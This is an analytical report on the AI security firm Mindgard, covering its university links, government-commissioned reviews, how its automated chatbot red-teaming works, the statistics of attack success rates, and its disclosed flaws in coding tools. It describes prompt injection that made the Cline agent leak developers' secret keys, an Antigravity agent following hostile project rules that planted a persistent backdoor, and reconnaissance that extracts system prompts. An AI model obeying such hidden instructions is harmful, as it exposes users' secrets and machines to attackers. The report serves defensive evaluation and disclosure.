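The company would own a student's software and any patentable invention, but not the knowledge behind them. If a student discovers that a certain kind of guardrail fails against a certain kind of attack, anybody can use that fact once it is public. Publication can therefore destroy the value of both the software and the invention. Rivals soon add a published attack to their products, and an inventor generally has to apply for a European patent before describing the invention in public. This gives the company a reason to keep work secret and delay papers, which doctoral students need to get academic jobs.

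The laboratory has continued to publish, including a 2025 paper on evading guardrails and a 2026 paper on kNNGuard. A secretive company might have kept this work private, so the papers are decent evidence that the company has no general ban on publishing, although outsiders cannot tell which results it held back or for how long.

I would worry more about research that never starts.

Garraghan helps to run the laboratory and has significant control of Mindgard. A student who suspected that automated tests miss the most serious flaws would be asking him to support a study that might damage his business. He might well agree, but some students would choose an easier topic without asking him. A second supervisor with no stake in the company would help, as would a written right to publish after a fixed delay.

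Another objection is that the public paid for part of the early work, yet exclusive ownership prevents other companies from building on the students' software, even if they would make better use of it. The usual defence is that software without an exclusive owner often stays on a university server, because no company will pay to develop something its competitors can get for free. That defence is stronger for a finished invention than for several years of research not yet done.

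It is unclear how far the plan has gone. The laboratory lists ten doctoral students, well short of 18, but some of the researchers may belong to other groups or have already left.

### The government asks a vendor for the evidence

DSIT commissioned Mindgard to review available advice on protecting AI from attackers. Garraghan wrote the study, dated February 2024, while he was the company's chief executive. He searched academic databases, company websites, government documents and industry frameworks, mostly for material published since January 2020. He chose 67 publications, including 30 academic papers, 18 government documents and 14 documents from technology companies.

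The publications contained 45 different recommendations. Some are technical, such as removing suspicious examples from training data or limiting how many queries a customer can send, which makes model extraction harder. Others are organisational, such as training staff and keeping an inventory of AI projects. Garraghan thought many of these were ordinary security practice under a new name.

He also found that the main frameworks overlapped considerably and sometimes cited one another, so a recommendation that appears in five of them may go back to a single paper. Some of the advice was also vague. Two well-known frameworks listed at least 16 general controls against model extraction, and Garraghan could not see how some of them would work. Encryption, for example, does not help much when the model has to give its customers readable answers.

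In the same study, Garraghan found 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI systems that organisations were using. Fewer than 30% of these (at most six) were actual security incidents, and the rest were demonstrations by researchers. Two of the incidents were large frauds. In China, criminals bought photographs and used them to make videos that fooled a tax system's facial recognition, then obtained $77 million with fake invoices. In California, a man used forged driving licences to get past an automated identity check and filed 180 false unemployment claims, which paid out at least $3.4 million. Both frauds exploited systems that check faces or documents, so they provide little evidence about the risks of chatbots.

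There was even less evidence about the remedies:

| Evidence for the recommended fix | Share |
|---|---|
| Somebody had tested it | 7% |
| Inferred from academic work on similar models | 26% |
| No supporting evidence | 27% |
| No fix reported | 40% |

The 7% covers only two cases. Two out of 23 would be nearly 9%, so the percentages probably count individual fixes, with some vulnerabilities having more than one. Garraghan assumed that many organisations in the last group had fixed the problem without telling anybody. That is plausible, but buyers still have almost no public evidence about which defences work.

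### A conflict of interest

Mindgard had a commercial interest in the study's findings, because a report of serious, neglected risks would help to sell its product. The study's second page directed readers to the company's website. Garraghan chose the academic papers partly by his judgement of their impact, and he cited several by his own group. Two of the study's 45 recommendations were to attack one's own AI system in a controlled setting and to carry out red-teaming. Garraghan also expected organisations to buy more AI security products.

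Yet the most memorable findings are awkward for a company in this business: real incidents were rare, much of the advice was conventional, and almost nobody had tested the fixes. A vendor trying to frighten its customers would be unlikely to emphasise them. Garraghan also stated that his selection depended on his own expertise and might have missed things. The numbers therefore deserve more trust than the conclusions drawn from them. He writes in his summary that the reported risks "strongly justify" new recommendations, but six incidents or fewer are weak support for that claim. The same risks could equally justify waiting for better evidence or applying ordinary security practice more carefully.

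DSIT had some reason to ask a vendor, because few people knew the subject well in early 2024 and many of those who did worked for companies that sold AI or protection for it. DSIT could have reduced the problem by having a second researcher, with nothing to sell, choose and classify the sources independently, but the study describes no such check.

In January 2025 the government published its voluntary Code of Practice, and the study was part of the background to it. DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025) explains that the Code followed guidelines from the National Cyber Security Centre, a public consultation and "various research". DSIT does not say which studies led to which rules, so Mindgard's influence on the text is hard to measure. The Code recommends that organisations use independent security testers with skills relevant to AI, which is good for Mindgard's business. But Garraghan was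 collecting advice that governments and other companies had already given, so the Code could easily have included the recommendation without him.

The Code is voluntary, but it may still matter abroad because DSIT planned to use it as the basis for a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Large customers often require suppliers to meet such standards, so a recommendation to hire testers can become a condition of winning a contract.

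### A larger review from the same university

DSIT later turned to Lancaster again, this time to the university itself. Nick Race, a professor of networked systems, led a review of research on AI security, with Edward Austin as lead author and Tessa Wilkie as the third author. They used data-driven methods to identify more than 9,100 sources from the peer-reviewed literature since 2020 and to find subjects that researchers had neglected. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists five:

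- ways to guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data an AI system uses
- the security of the infrastructure beneath generative AI and agents
- the risks that users create or face, for example by relying on false answers
- where third-party models come from and how their developers trained them
- how to dispose of an AI system safely at the end of its life

The team also found significant gaps in research on the security of agents, and expected this research to increase as agents become more common.

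Garraghan reviewed what organisations should do and whether it worked, which required close reading of a few dozen documents. To find what researchers had overlooked, Race's team reviewed 9,100 sources, too many for a small group to read closely enough to judge each one. A subject can also have few papers because it is unimportant or easy, so counting papers is an imperfect way to find neglected subjects. Peer-reviewed literature also leaves out most company blogs and vulnerability reports, where many flaws in commercial products are first disclosed.

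Colleagues of Garraghan wrote the larger review. They had a less direct interest in its result than he had in his, but Austin and Wilkie worked in the same school, at a university that promotes Mindgard as a success. Their list does little to advertise the company, though, because attacking a finished chatbot reveals little about who handled its training data and nothing about what happens to the model after its owner switches it off.

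## How automated red-teaming works, as sold since 2024

Suppose the online shop hires Mindgard to test its refund chatbot. The shop connects the chatbot to Mindgard's software, which finds out what the chatbot can do, attacks it, judges its answers and produces a report. The shop then fixes what it can and runs the test again. Customers can control most of this by typing commands into a command-line tool. Mindgard's *CLI Reference* lists the commands.

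### Connecting the chatbot

The software needs the web address that receives the chatbot's messages, the format of the messages and replies, and an access key if the chatbot requires one. The shop also creates a project to hold the results. Mindgard warns that a test may run even if the chatbot cannot understand the messages, making the results meaningless. One command checks for this problem by sending a simple greeting and looking for a reply, and Mindgard tells customers not to continue until the check succeeds.

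The shop can also supply a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, to see how the chatbot behaves under different instructions. It does not have to hand over the model or source code, because the attacks arrive the same way customers' messages do. The shop would be wise to connect a copy of the chatbot with invented orders, since a successful attack on the live one could pay out real money.

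### Reconnaissance

Human testers usually study a system before they attack it. In March 2026 Mindgard (2026) added an automated version of this step, which it called the industry's first for AI models, agents and applications. The software sends the chatbot questions intended to reveal its system prompt, its tools, and the kinds of text it can read and write. It also checks for a guardrail and tries to identify the product. If the guardrail blocks these questions, the customer can switch on a more forceful version, which sends about 100 to 150 extra requests.

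To map the tools, Mindgard lists those that the target mentions most often, along with the information each one needs. For the shop, the list might include the order database and the refund system. Counting mentions makes sense because a language model can invent a tool but is less likely to invent the same one repeatedly. The count is not proof, since a model could repeatedly name a tool that most shops' chatbots have but this one lacks. The shop's developers already know the correct list, so this step shows them how much a stranger could find out.

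Reconnaissance should save effort, since there is no point in trying to trigger a refund from a chatbot that cannot issue one. Mindgard's *AI Attack Library* contrasts this approach with that of rivals that "blindly fire prompts", and promises more serious findings with less noise. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures for how many more flaws reconnaissance finds.

### Choosing and sending the attacks

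An attack library is a collection of techniques for getting a target to misbehave. The categories Mindgard listed in 2024 included jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction, poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and membership inference (working out whether somebody's record was in that data). The software normally selects techniques that suit the target, but Mindgard lets customers include or exclude them by name or category.

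A technique is a way of presenting a request, so the software also needs requests to present. The shop can use Mindgard's prompt sets or supply its own file of 3 to 1,000 prompts. The shop can also describe a rule, such as "never promise a refund", and have the software write prompts that try to break it. The software writes 15 prompts unless the shop asks for more, and it can make them sound innocent or forceful.

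Fifty prompts, each presented in 20 ways and repeated 10 times, make 10,000 messages. At the software's default limit of 3,600 requests a minute, sending them would take less than three minutes if the chatbot could handle that rate.

Most of these attacks consist of a single message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker adapts each new message to the chatbot's last answer. Mindgard offers two types, one that uses role play and one that approaches its goal in small steps. Every message may look harmless on its own, so a guardrail that reads one message at a time can miss the attack.

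The default settings favour breadth over depth. The software sends each prompt once and uses the fastest of three test modes, and customers have to contact Mindgard to enable the two more thorough ones. A customer who keeps these defaults could easily miss an attack that works only one time in fifty.

### Judging the answers

Reading 10,000 answers by hand is impractical, so the software needs a judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A simple judge searches each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It makes obvious mistakes because a chatbot can apologise and then comply, so many tools use a language model as the judge.

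Mindgard's *Introducing Policy* (2025) describes how customers can write their own rules in ordinary English. For example, a shop could forbid its chatbot to recommend a competitor. A language model hosted by Mindgard reads each answer and flags any that break the rules. Customers can also tell the software to ignore answers containing a certain word, such as the "BLOCKED" that their guardrail returns. Because Mindgard stores the answers, customers can apply a new rule to old results without repeating the attacks.

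The choice of rules can change the result considerably. In one demonstration, Mindgard scored a batch of answers from OpenAI's model under a rule that refusals must be brief and free of moralising. The risk scores rose sharply, although the model had refused the harmful requests. Mindgard argues that a long refusal may give an attacker hints. That may sometimes happen, but most people would not call a moralising refusal a security failure, and a manager who saw only the higher score might think the chatbot had started complying with harmful requests.

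Mindgard's *MITRE Atlas™ Adviser* acknowledges that this classification "is not and cannot be 100% accurate", and customers can correct individual results. For an agent, records of its actions are often better evidence than the text of its answers. The shop's chatbot might write "I have refunded you" without doing anything, or refuse politely after issuing the refund, and the refund system's records would show which had happened. Mindgard's *Overview* of jailbreaks points out that a chatbot's statement about a refund might be legally binding on the company, so the false claim could still matter.

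### The report, the fixes and the next test

The report shows how many answers the judge flagged for each type of threat and how often each attack succeeded. It includes every message and reply, so the shop can check the judge's decisions. A graph compares the latest test with earlier ones on the same target. The report also matches its findings to public lists of attacks and risks, including ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. This helps a security team describe an AI flaw in terms its auditors may already know.

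For jailbreaks, Mindgard suggests four kinds of fix: cleaning up incoming text, adding guardrails, improving the system prompt, and training the model further to resist attacks. A company that rents its model may be able to use only the first three. In a worked example, Mindgard changed a system prompt to discourage the model from answering hypothetical questions, then repeated the test and found less risk from that attack. It warned that the change had not fixed every jailbreak, and that adjusting the prompt alone cannot win the arms race with attackers.

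A fix like this can also make the chatbot refuse ordinary questions, which an attack test does not measure. A customer might ask, "If my kettle broke next year, could I get a refund?" That question is also hypothetical, but the shop wants the chatbot to answer it. The shop should therefore repeat a set of ordinary questions along with the attacks.

Mindgard publishes an example of how to run its tests automatically whenever developers change the code or the model on GitHub, a website where many companies store their software. The customer sets a threshold, and a bad enough result can stop the update. The *CLI Reference* confusingly defines the threshold as the percentage of tests that must pass, but adds that results above it fail the check. Only the second statement fits the option's name, "risk threshold". A customer who set it to 95, thinking that 95% of the tests had to pass, might accept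 almost anything. Customers should also test on a fixed schedule, because the supplier of a rented model might update it when the customer has changed nothing.

### Would a person find more?

Mindgard claims that its platform cuts a risk assessment from weeks to hours and is 20 times faster, but does not publish the comparison behind either figure. The best public numbers comparing software with human testers come from Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied Crucible, a free website run by Dreadnode, the company they worked for, where people practise attacking AI systems.

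Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. The researchers looked at each person's work on each challenge and recorded whether that person eventually solved it:

| How the person worked | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Only with software | 76.9% |
| Partly with software and partly by hand | 63.1% |
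| Only by hand | 47.6% |

The first two groups together solved 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for manual work. Software often did best on challenges that required systematic searching. Manual work sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea, and people who solved these by hand were often about five times faster.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of software. People chose their own methods, and somebody who can write an attack program may well be a better attacker in other ways. The researchers also had to work out who had used software, and began by labelling sessions of ten messages or fewer as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. Somebody who sent five messages out of curiosity and left would therefore normally count as a manual failure. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded in these challenges, so persistence matters a great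 deal, and a program can keep trying after a person might lose interest.

A fairer experiment would be hard to design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human result is a poor measure of what an expert can do. Counting attempts does not help much either, because a program may need far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner or find more flaws.

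People and software also find different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches discover. But automated methods did not arrive on their own at some strategies that people invented, including attacks spread over several messages. Once discovered, such a strategy often works on many models, and a vendor can add it to its library. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes a combined process in which software generates the attacks and people select the relevant ones. The shop might sensibly have an expert look for new kinds of attack once or twice a year and let software repeat the known ones after every update.

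### What it costs

Mindgard does not publish a price, and the software review site G2 confirms in its *Mindgard Pricing Overview* that the company has supplied none. In 2024, Mindgard offered a free version limited to five combinations of attacks and priced the full product on request, according to its page *Get Started for Free*.

Some competitors publish prices on AWS Marketplace. *F5 AI Red Team* is listed at $100,000 for 12 months. F5 charges by the number of reports, each covering one round of tests, but the listing does not make clear how many reports that price includes. *Pillar Security Platform* costs $175,000 a year and is a broader product that also finds and protects a company's AI agents.

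Human testers charge by the day. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), which the company supplied to a British government marketplace, lists AI red-teaming at £1,000 to £1,350 a day before tax. *G Cloud 14* (2026), another supplier's price list, shows day rates of £1,600 for AI penetration testing and £1,200 for ordinary penetration testing.

At the August 2026 exchange rate, $100,000 was worth about £74,000, enough for 46 to 74 days of human testing at £1,000 to £1,600 a day. These are list prices, and large customers can probably negotiate. A shop with one chatbot that rarely changes could spend £10,000 to £16,000 on ten days of human testing. Software at F5's price makes more sense for a bank with dozens of AI systems that change every week.

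### The free alternatives

A company can also run automated tests without paying a vendor. Three open-source tools are widely known:

- garak scans language models for weaknesses. NVIDIA, the chip company, maintains it, and Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* considers it a natural first tool for teams that already run their own models.
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, provides what Mulla and colleagues call a framework for generating prompt attacks systematically.
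- Promptfoo tests both the quality and the security of AI applications. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* offers up to 10,000 attack requests a month at no charge.

Ten thousand requests are enough to try 100 prompts 100 times each, which would be a reasonable test of one small chatbot if someone at the shop knew which prompts to use.

Mindgard answers that customers have to configure, operate and maintain these tools, and interpret the results, themselves. Its own service adds continuous testing, help deciding what to fix first, reports for executives, and evidence for auditors. Promptfoo's paid version similarly includes shared dashboards, continuous monitoring, higher limits and guaranteed support. Much of what customers pay for is therefore organisation and labour, which can be worth a lot to a company without specialists but does not show that the paid attacks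 are stronger.

Mindgard also claims to have stronger attacks because it adds what it learns from flaws in well-known AI products to a private knowledge base. The shop can check this by running a free tool on its chatbot, then asking Mindgard for a trial on the same chatbot to see what else it finds. Zeltser (2026), in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, likewise advises buyers to try a few products in their own environment, because competing products differ more in daily operation than in demonstrations. He also suggests asking whether the buyer's team could turn the findings into fixes. A better list of faults will not help the shop much if nobody there has time to change the chatbot.

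### What an attack success rate means

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts scored as successful. If the judge marks 42 of 500 attempts as successes, the measured rate is 8.4%, but the true rate could be less than half that.

Suppose that 4% of the 500 attempts really succeed, which is 20 attempts. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
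|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports a success | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Judge reports a failure | 2 | 456 | 458 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

More than half of the reported successes are false alarms. The judge labels about 95% of attacks correctly, but so many attacks fail that the failures it mislabels as successes outnumber the real successes it catches.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

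reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If 4% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 5% of failures, the reported success rate is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.084, or 8.4%. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04. But a small mistake in those error rates can change the result considerably. If the judge actually flags 7% of failures instead of 5%, the same reported rate of 8.4% implies a true rate of only 1.7%.

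If the shop repairs the chatbot so that all 500 attacks fail, the judge will still flag about 5% of them, and the count will fall only from 42 to about 25. If the shop has set its threshold for updates at 3%, the repaired chatbot will keep failing the test. The simplest remedy is for a person to read the flagged answers, which would remove the 24 false alarms from the first test. Finding that test's two missed successes would mean reading some of the other 458 answers too.

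The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. One vendor might therefore report a 1% success rate and another 63% for the same attack on the same chatbot.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to work. Two chatbots can face 100 hostile prompts each, with the same average success rate of 1%, and still have very different weaknesses. Every prompt might work one time in a hundred against the first chatbot, while one prompt always works against the second and the others never do. After 100 tries of each prompt, about 63 prompts will have worked at least once against the first chatbot, compared with one against the second. The second may also be much easier to fix, because its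 developers can reproduce the problem whenever they like.

A test with no successes also leaves some doubt. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049. A tester who sees 300 failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no successes is 3 divided by the number of tries.

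The limit applies only to the kinds of attack tried. Three hundred failed role-play attempts are little evidence about whether instructions hidden in an email would work. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every successful attack, so it is too optimistic if the judge misses some.

### When two scores can be compared

Buyers want to know which model is safer or which vendor finds more flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, argue that attack success rates often cannot support such comparisons, because two rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing.

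Jailbreak success rates are often hard to compare because methods get different numbers of tries. A paper by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 chances to succeed on each prompt, while the older one was judged on a single final answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

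The prompts also may not measure what a buyer assumes, because some are acceptable questions, and a model that answers those has not failed a safety test. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful questions, including one requesting tips on using adult dating apps, and reported attack success rates above 80% on political questions against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political questions against OpenAI's rules and found only one clear violation, with seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

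A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. With the first model, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, for a reported rate of 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for a reported rate of 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. Such differences occur in practice. Earlier researchers found that two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for misbehaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

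The mix of attacks can matter even more. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and ran them in the same way. Success rates against a single model could range from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack. Suppose one vendor's library has 10 attacks that work 90% of the time and 20 that never work, while another's has 20 that work 90% of the time and 10 that never work. For the same chatbot, the first vendor will report an average success rate of 30% and the second 60%.

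Vendors score results on different scales. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* counts a judge's score of 0.3 or more as a breach by default, though customers can change that threshold. Giskard's *Review scan results* uses grades from A to D, where a D means at least one critical problem. A D cannot be converted into a percentage of successful attacks, because a chatbot with a single critical flaw could resist almost every attack.

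Some toolmakers accept much of this criticism. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* reports that the company's staff regularly cannot reproduce published rates without details that most papers omit. It recommends treating poorly documented rates as "directional, not comparable". *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) proposes guidelines for reducing noise and bias, but recognises that some of the current limitations exist for practical reasons.

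Two models' scores are comparable if one tester sends both the same attacks, with the same number of tries, and people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model. Comparing two vendors is harder because the attacks are part of what the buyer is comparing. The shop could give both vendors the same copy of its chatbot, the same goals and the same number of messages, then have its own staff confirm the successes. It should count distinct flaws as well as successful attempts, because eighteen successes might all exploit one flaw, and a vendor that finds three different flaws once each may be more useful.

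Vendors can reply that most customers do not need a ranking, because they want to know whether their own system is getting better or worse. Mindgard's history graph shows this, and its documentation includes a case where flagged answers increased after a system prompt change weakened the protection. This is a good argument, since a judge that makes the same mistakes every month can still detect a large change.

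A chatbot's scores can be compared over time only if the test stays the same. Mindgard automatically tests each update against its latest capabilities and keeps adding attacks to its library, so a shop's chatbot could score worse in a month when nobody changed it. To tell whether the chatbot or the test has changed, the shop can keep a fixed set of attacks for measuring trends and run the new ones separately. Mindgard also stores the chatbot's answers, so the shop can judge old and new results by the same policy.

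Small changes may also be due to chance. If hits fall from 42 in 500 attempts to 35 in the next 500, a difference at least that large would appear about 40% of the time even if the chatbot had not changed, assuming the attempts are independent. The shop would need a bigger fall, or many more attempts, before telling its directors the fix had worked.

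## What Mindgard has found in AI products, 2025 to 2026

Mindgard tests its customers' systems in private, but it also looks for flaws in well-known AI products and reports them to the vendors. These reports are better evidence of Mindgard's skill than its marketing is, because outsiders can check some of them and vendors have to decide whether to fix the flaws.

Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a public register that charts its reports since mid-2025, gave these totals in November 2026:

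| | Flaws | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to vendors | 156 | 100% |
| Accepted by vendors as valid | 132 | 85% |
| Fixed by vendors | 98 | 63% |

The flaws affected 38 products from 24 vendors. For scale, Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related flaws from 2025 in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many reported flaws never get a CVE number.

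The 98 fixes are the most convincing of Mindgard's totals, because vendors rarely fix flaws they consider harmless, even if they confirm that the flaws exist. Anthropic, which publishes a similar tally of the flaws it reports, also considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws. It adds that patches take a long time to appear, so some of Mindgard's 58 unfixed flaws may be unfixed only because they are recent.

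### How many of the flaws are public

Mindgard claims more disclosed flaws in its marketing than the register supports. Its August 2026 announcement of a funding round that included .406 Ventures said the platform had helped "uncover and publicly disclose" more than 150 flaws. The company's website has since claimed that its research produced "175+ publicly disclosed AI vulnerabilities".

The register's 156 flaws include some that Mindgard has reported privately but not yet published. These are marked "Upcoming" and list only a title and the vendor's name. The first 15 entries were all marked this way in November, so Mindgard had published at most 141 of the 156. The website's figure is higher than the total number reported. It may include findings from before mid-2025, such as the laboratory's work on evading guardrails, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

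The simplest explanation for the August figure is that Mindgard counted flaws it had disclosed only to vendors as publicly disclosed. Keeping an unfixed flaw private is good practice, so the upcoming entries are not a problem in themselves. But a buyer who reads "publicly disclosed" will assume that outsiders can check the flaws, which they cannot do from a title alone.

### Mostly ordinary software flaws

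The titles of the 15 upcoming entries show what kinds of flaw Mindgard has been finding lately. Six are in NVIDIA's software for running models quickly, and five are in Ray Serve, Anyscale's program for making models available over a network. Three are in Joblib, a tool for saving data and models to files, and one is in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which also runs models. None of the 15 depends on getting a language model to do anything.

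Seven of them concern model files. Suppose the online shop downloads a free model to sort its emails. If the program that opens the file doesn't check it properly, an attacker can hide code in the file that runs as soon as the shop loads it. The attacker then controls the shop's computer, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

The other eight concern messages between computers. Companies often spread a large model across several machines, and each machine must verify that a message comes from one of the others. One of the NVIDIA titles describes an attacker registering a fake machine and hijacking requests meant for the real ones. Programmers dealt with similar mistakes in web servers and databases long before ChatGPT.

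The advisories that Mindgard has already published include more failures of language models:

| Product | Flaws | Reported | Published | Days between | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 3 | 27 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 83 | Prompt injection |
| Zed | 2 | 16 November 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 31 | Project settings could run commands |
| Google Antigravity | 1 | 19 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 6 | Agent obeyed a hostile project |
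| Cursor | 1 | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | 211 | Editor ran a planted program |

All four products help people write software. Cline is an AI agent that works inside a code editor. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes how instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent send a developer's secret keys to an attacker. Mindgard published two more Cline flaws the same day, both of which let hidden instructions run an attacker's code. These are failures of the language model itself, because the agent could not reliably tell the code it was examining from the instructions it should follow.

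Mindgard found two flaws in Zed, another code editor, and neither depended on a model's judgement. *Zed IDE MCP Configuration Code Execution* (2025) describes how a project's settings could contain commands that ran when somebody opened the project. *Zed IDE LSP Configuration Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar flaw that required the developer to open a particular kind of file.

Of these 22 flaws (15 upcoming and 7 published), only the three in Cline and the one in Antigravity depend on how a model behaves. The 22 are not a random sample, so the proportion may differ across all 156. The labels are also debatable. The AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection that includes some of Mindgard's reports, has stopped adding to its own list of vulnerabilities and now files new submissions as "reports" because, it says, the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

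Ordinary software flaws can be more dangerous than failures of a model, because a planted program may run every time, while a prompt injection may work one time in fifty. But readers of Mindgard's marketing will probably take "AI vulnerabilities" to mean that an attacker can talk a chatbot into misbehaving, and most of these flaws are nothing like that.

### Google Antigravity: a backdoor that outlived the project

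On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a program in which AI agents plan, write and check code. Mindgard found a flaw in it the next day and reported it immediately.

When developers open a folder of code in Google's Antigravity IDE, they must choose whether to trust it. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025) reports that a malicious project, once trusted, could leave a backdoor on the developer's computer. The attacker's code would then run every time Antigravity started, even with no project open. Uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity did not remove the backdoor.

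Asking developers whether they trusted a folder gave little protection, because Antigravity's agent would not work in an untrusted one. Developers had to mark a stranger's code as trusted before the agent could check whether it was safe.

According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to a public list of known issues, which already warned that hostile text in a project could steer the agent into leaking data or running commands. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, after noticing that Google had widened the list's wording, Mindgard published the flaw.

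Google replied later that day that it had passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary. Its first impression was that the flaw wasn't serious enough to earn a reward. Mindgard's advisory does not record a fix.

Google treated the flaw as another result of prompt injection, a problem it had already admitted. Mindgard argued that it was not prompt injection, because the agent was obeying rules stored in a project, as Google had designed it to do.

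Google has the stronger case for calling this prompt injection, since the rules came from an attacker and worked against the user, which is what people usually mean by the term. But Mindgard was right on the more important point, that a warning that an agent might leak data does not prepare anyone for a backdoor that survives reinstallation. Google could also have prevented the backdoor without solving prompt injection, by using ordinary code to stop the agent from changing what Antigravity runs at startup, whatever text the agent had read.

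Publishing after six days was harder to justify. Google had reopened the report four days earlier, and Mindgard's article gave full technical details of an attack that Mindgard had found no setting to block. In Mindgard's favour, Google had already declined to fix the flaw once, and other researchers were publishing flaws in Antigravity that week, so attackers were probably looking for them too. Publication also prompted a substantive answer from Google within hours.

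### Cursor: a planted program

Cursor, a popular AI code editor from Anysphere, uses Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had planted a program with Git's name there, Cursor ran it without asking the user.

An attacker could therefore publish a useful-looking project and wait for developers to open it. The planted program would have the same access as the developer, which can include source code, login keys and cloud services (The Hacker News, 2026). Cursor also ran the program repeatedly while the project stayed open.

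This kind of mistake was already known. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's Git Credential Manager Core had the same weakness in 2020, and an update fixed it. In June 2026, a month before Mindgard published, the security company Cymulate reported similar flaws in several other AI coding tools.

The flaw's official CVE record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), numbers it CVE-2026-63093 and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.7 on a newer one. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, repeats both scores. The scores are high because the attacker needs no account on the victim's computer and can take over everything the victim can reach, though they are held down partly by the need for the victim to open the project. On 17 July the US cyber security agency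 CISA noted in the record that a demonstration of the attack existed, which is one step below evidence of real attacks.

#### Seven months of messages

According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company emailed Cursor on 15 December 2025, the day it found the flaw, and got no reply. On 13 January it asked on LinkedIn whether anybody had a contact at Cursor. Two days later Cursor's head of security explained that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

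HackerOne, which handled the programme's reports, closed Mindgard's report on 16 January as out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report after reproducing the flaw. It passed the details to Cursor by 20 January. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, but Cursor did not answer. On 1 June Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it published on 14 July.

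Cursor's security process failed in this case, but Cursor was still dealing with other people's reports during this time. On 13 February it published a fix for a different flaw involving Git, which the security firm Novee had reported.

#### Who is responsible for a hostile project?

Cursor replied publicly a day after Mindgard's article, in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company described a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects to open and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk. Flaws that depend on a malicious project therefore generally fall outside its bug bounty. Cursor apologised for the slow contact, writing "we take responsibility for that". It noted that the flaw affected only Windows and recommended a setting called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

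Customers can reasonably share responsibility for a risk they can see, such as that of downloading and running a stranger's program. But developers often open a stranger's code to check whether it is safe, and Cursor ran the planted program before they could look. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* makes this argument and adds that Workspace Trust was off by default. Turning it on disabled Cursor's AI features in untrusted folders, so customers would have lost their main reason for using Cursor.

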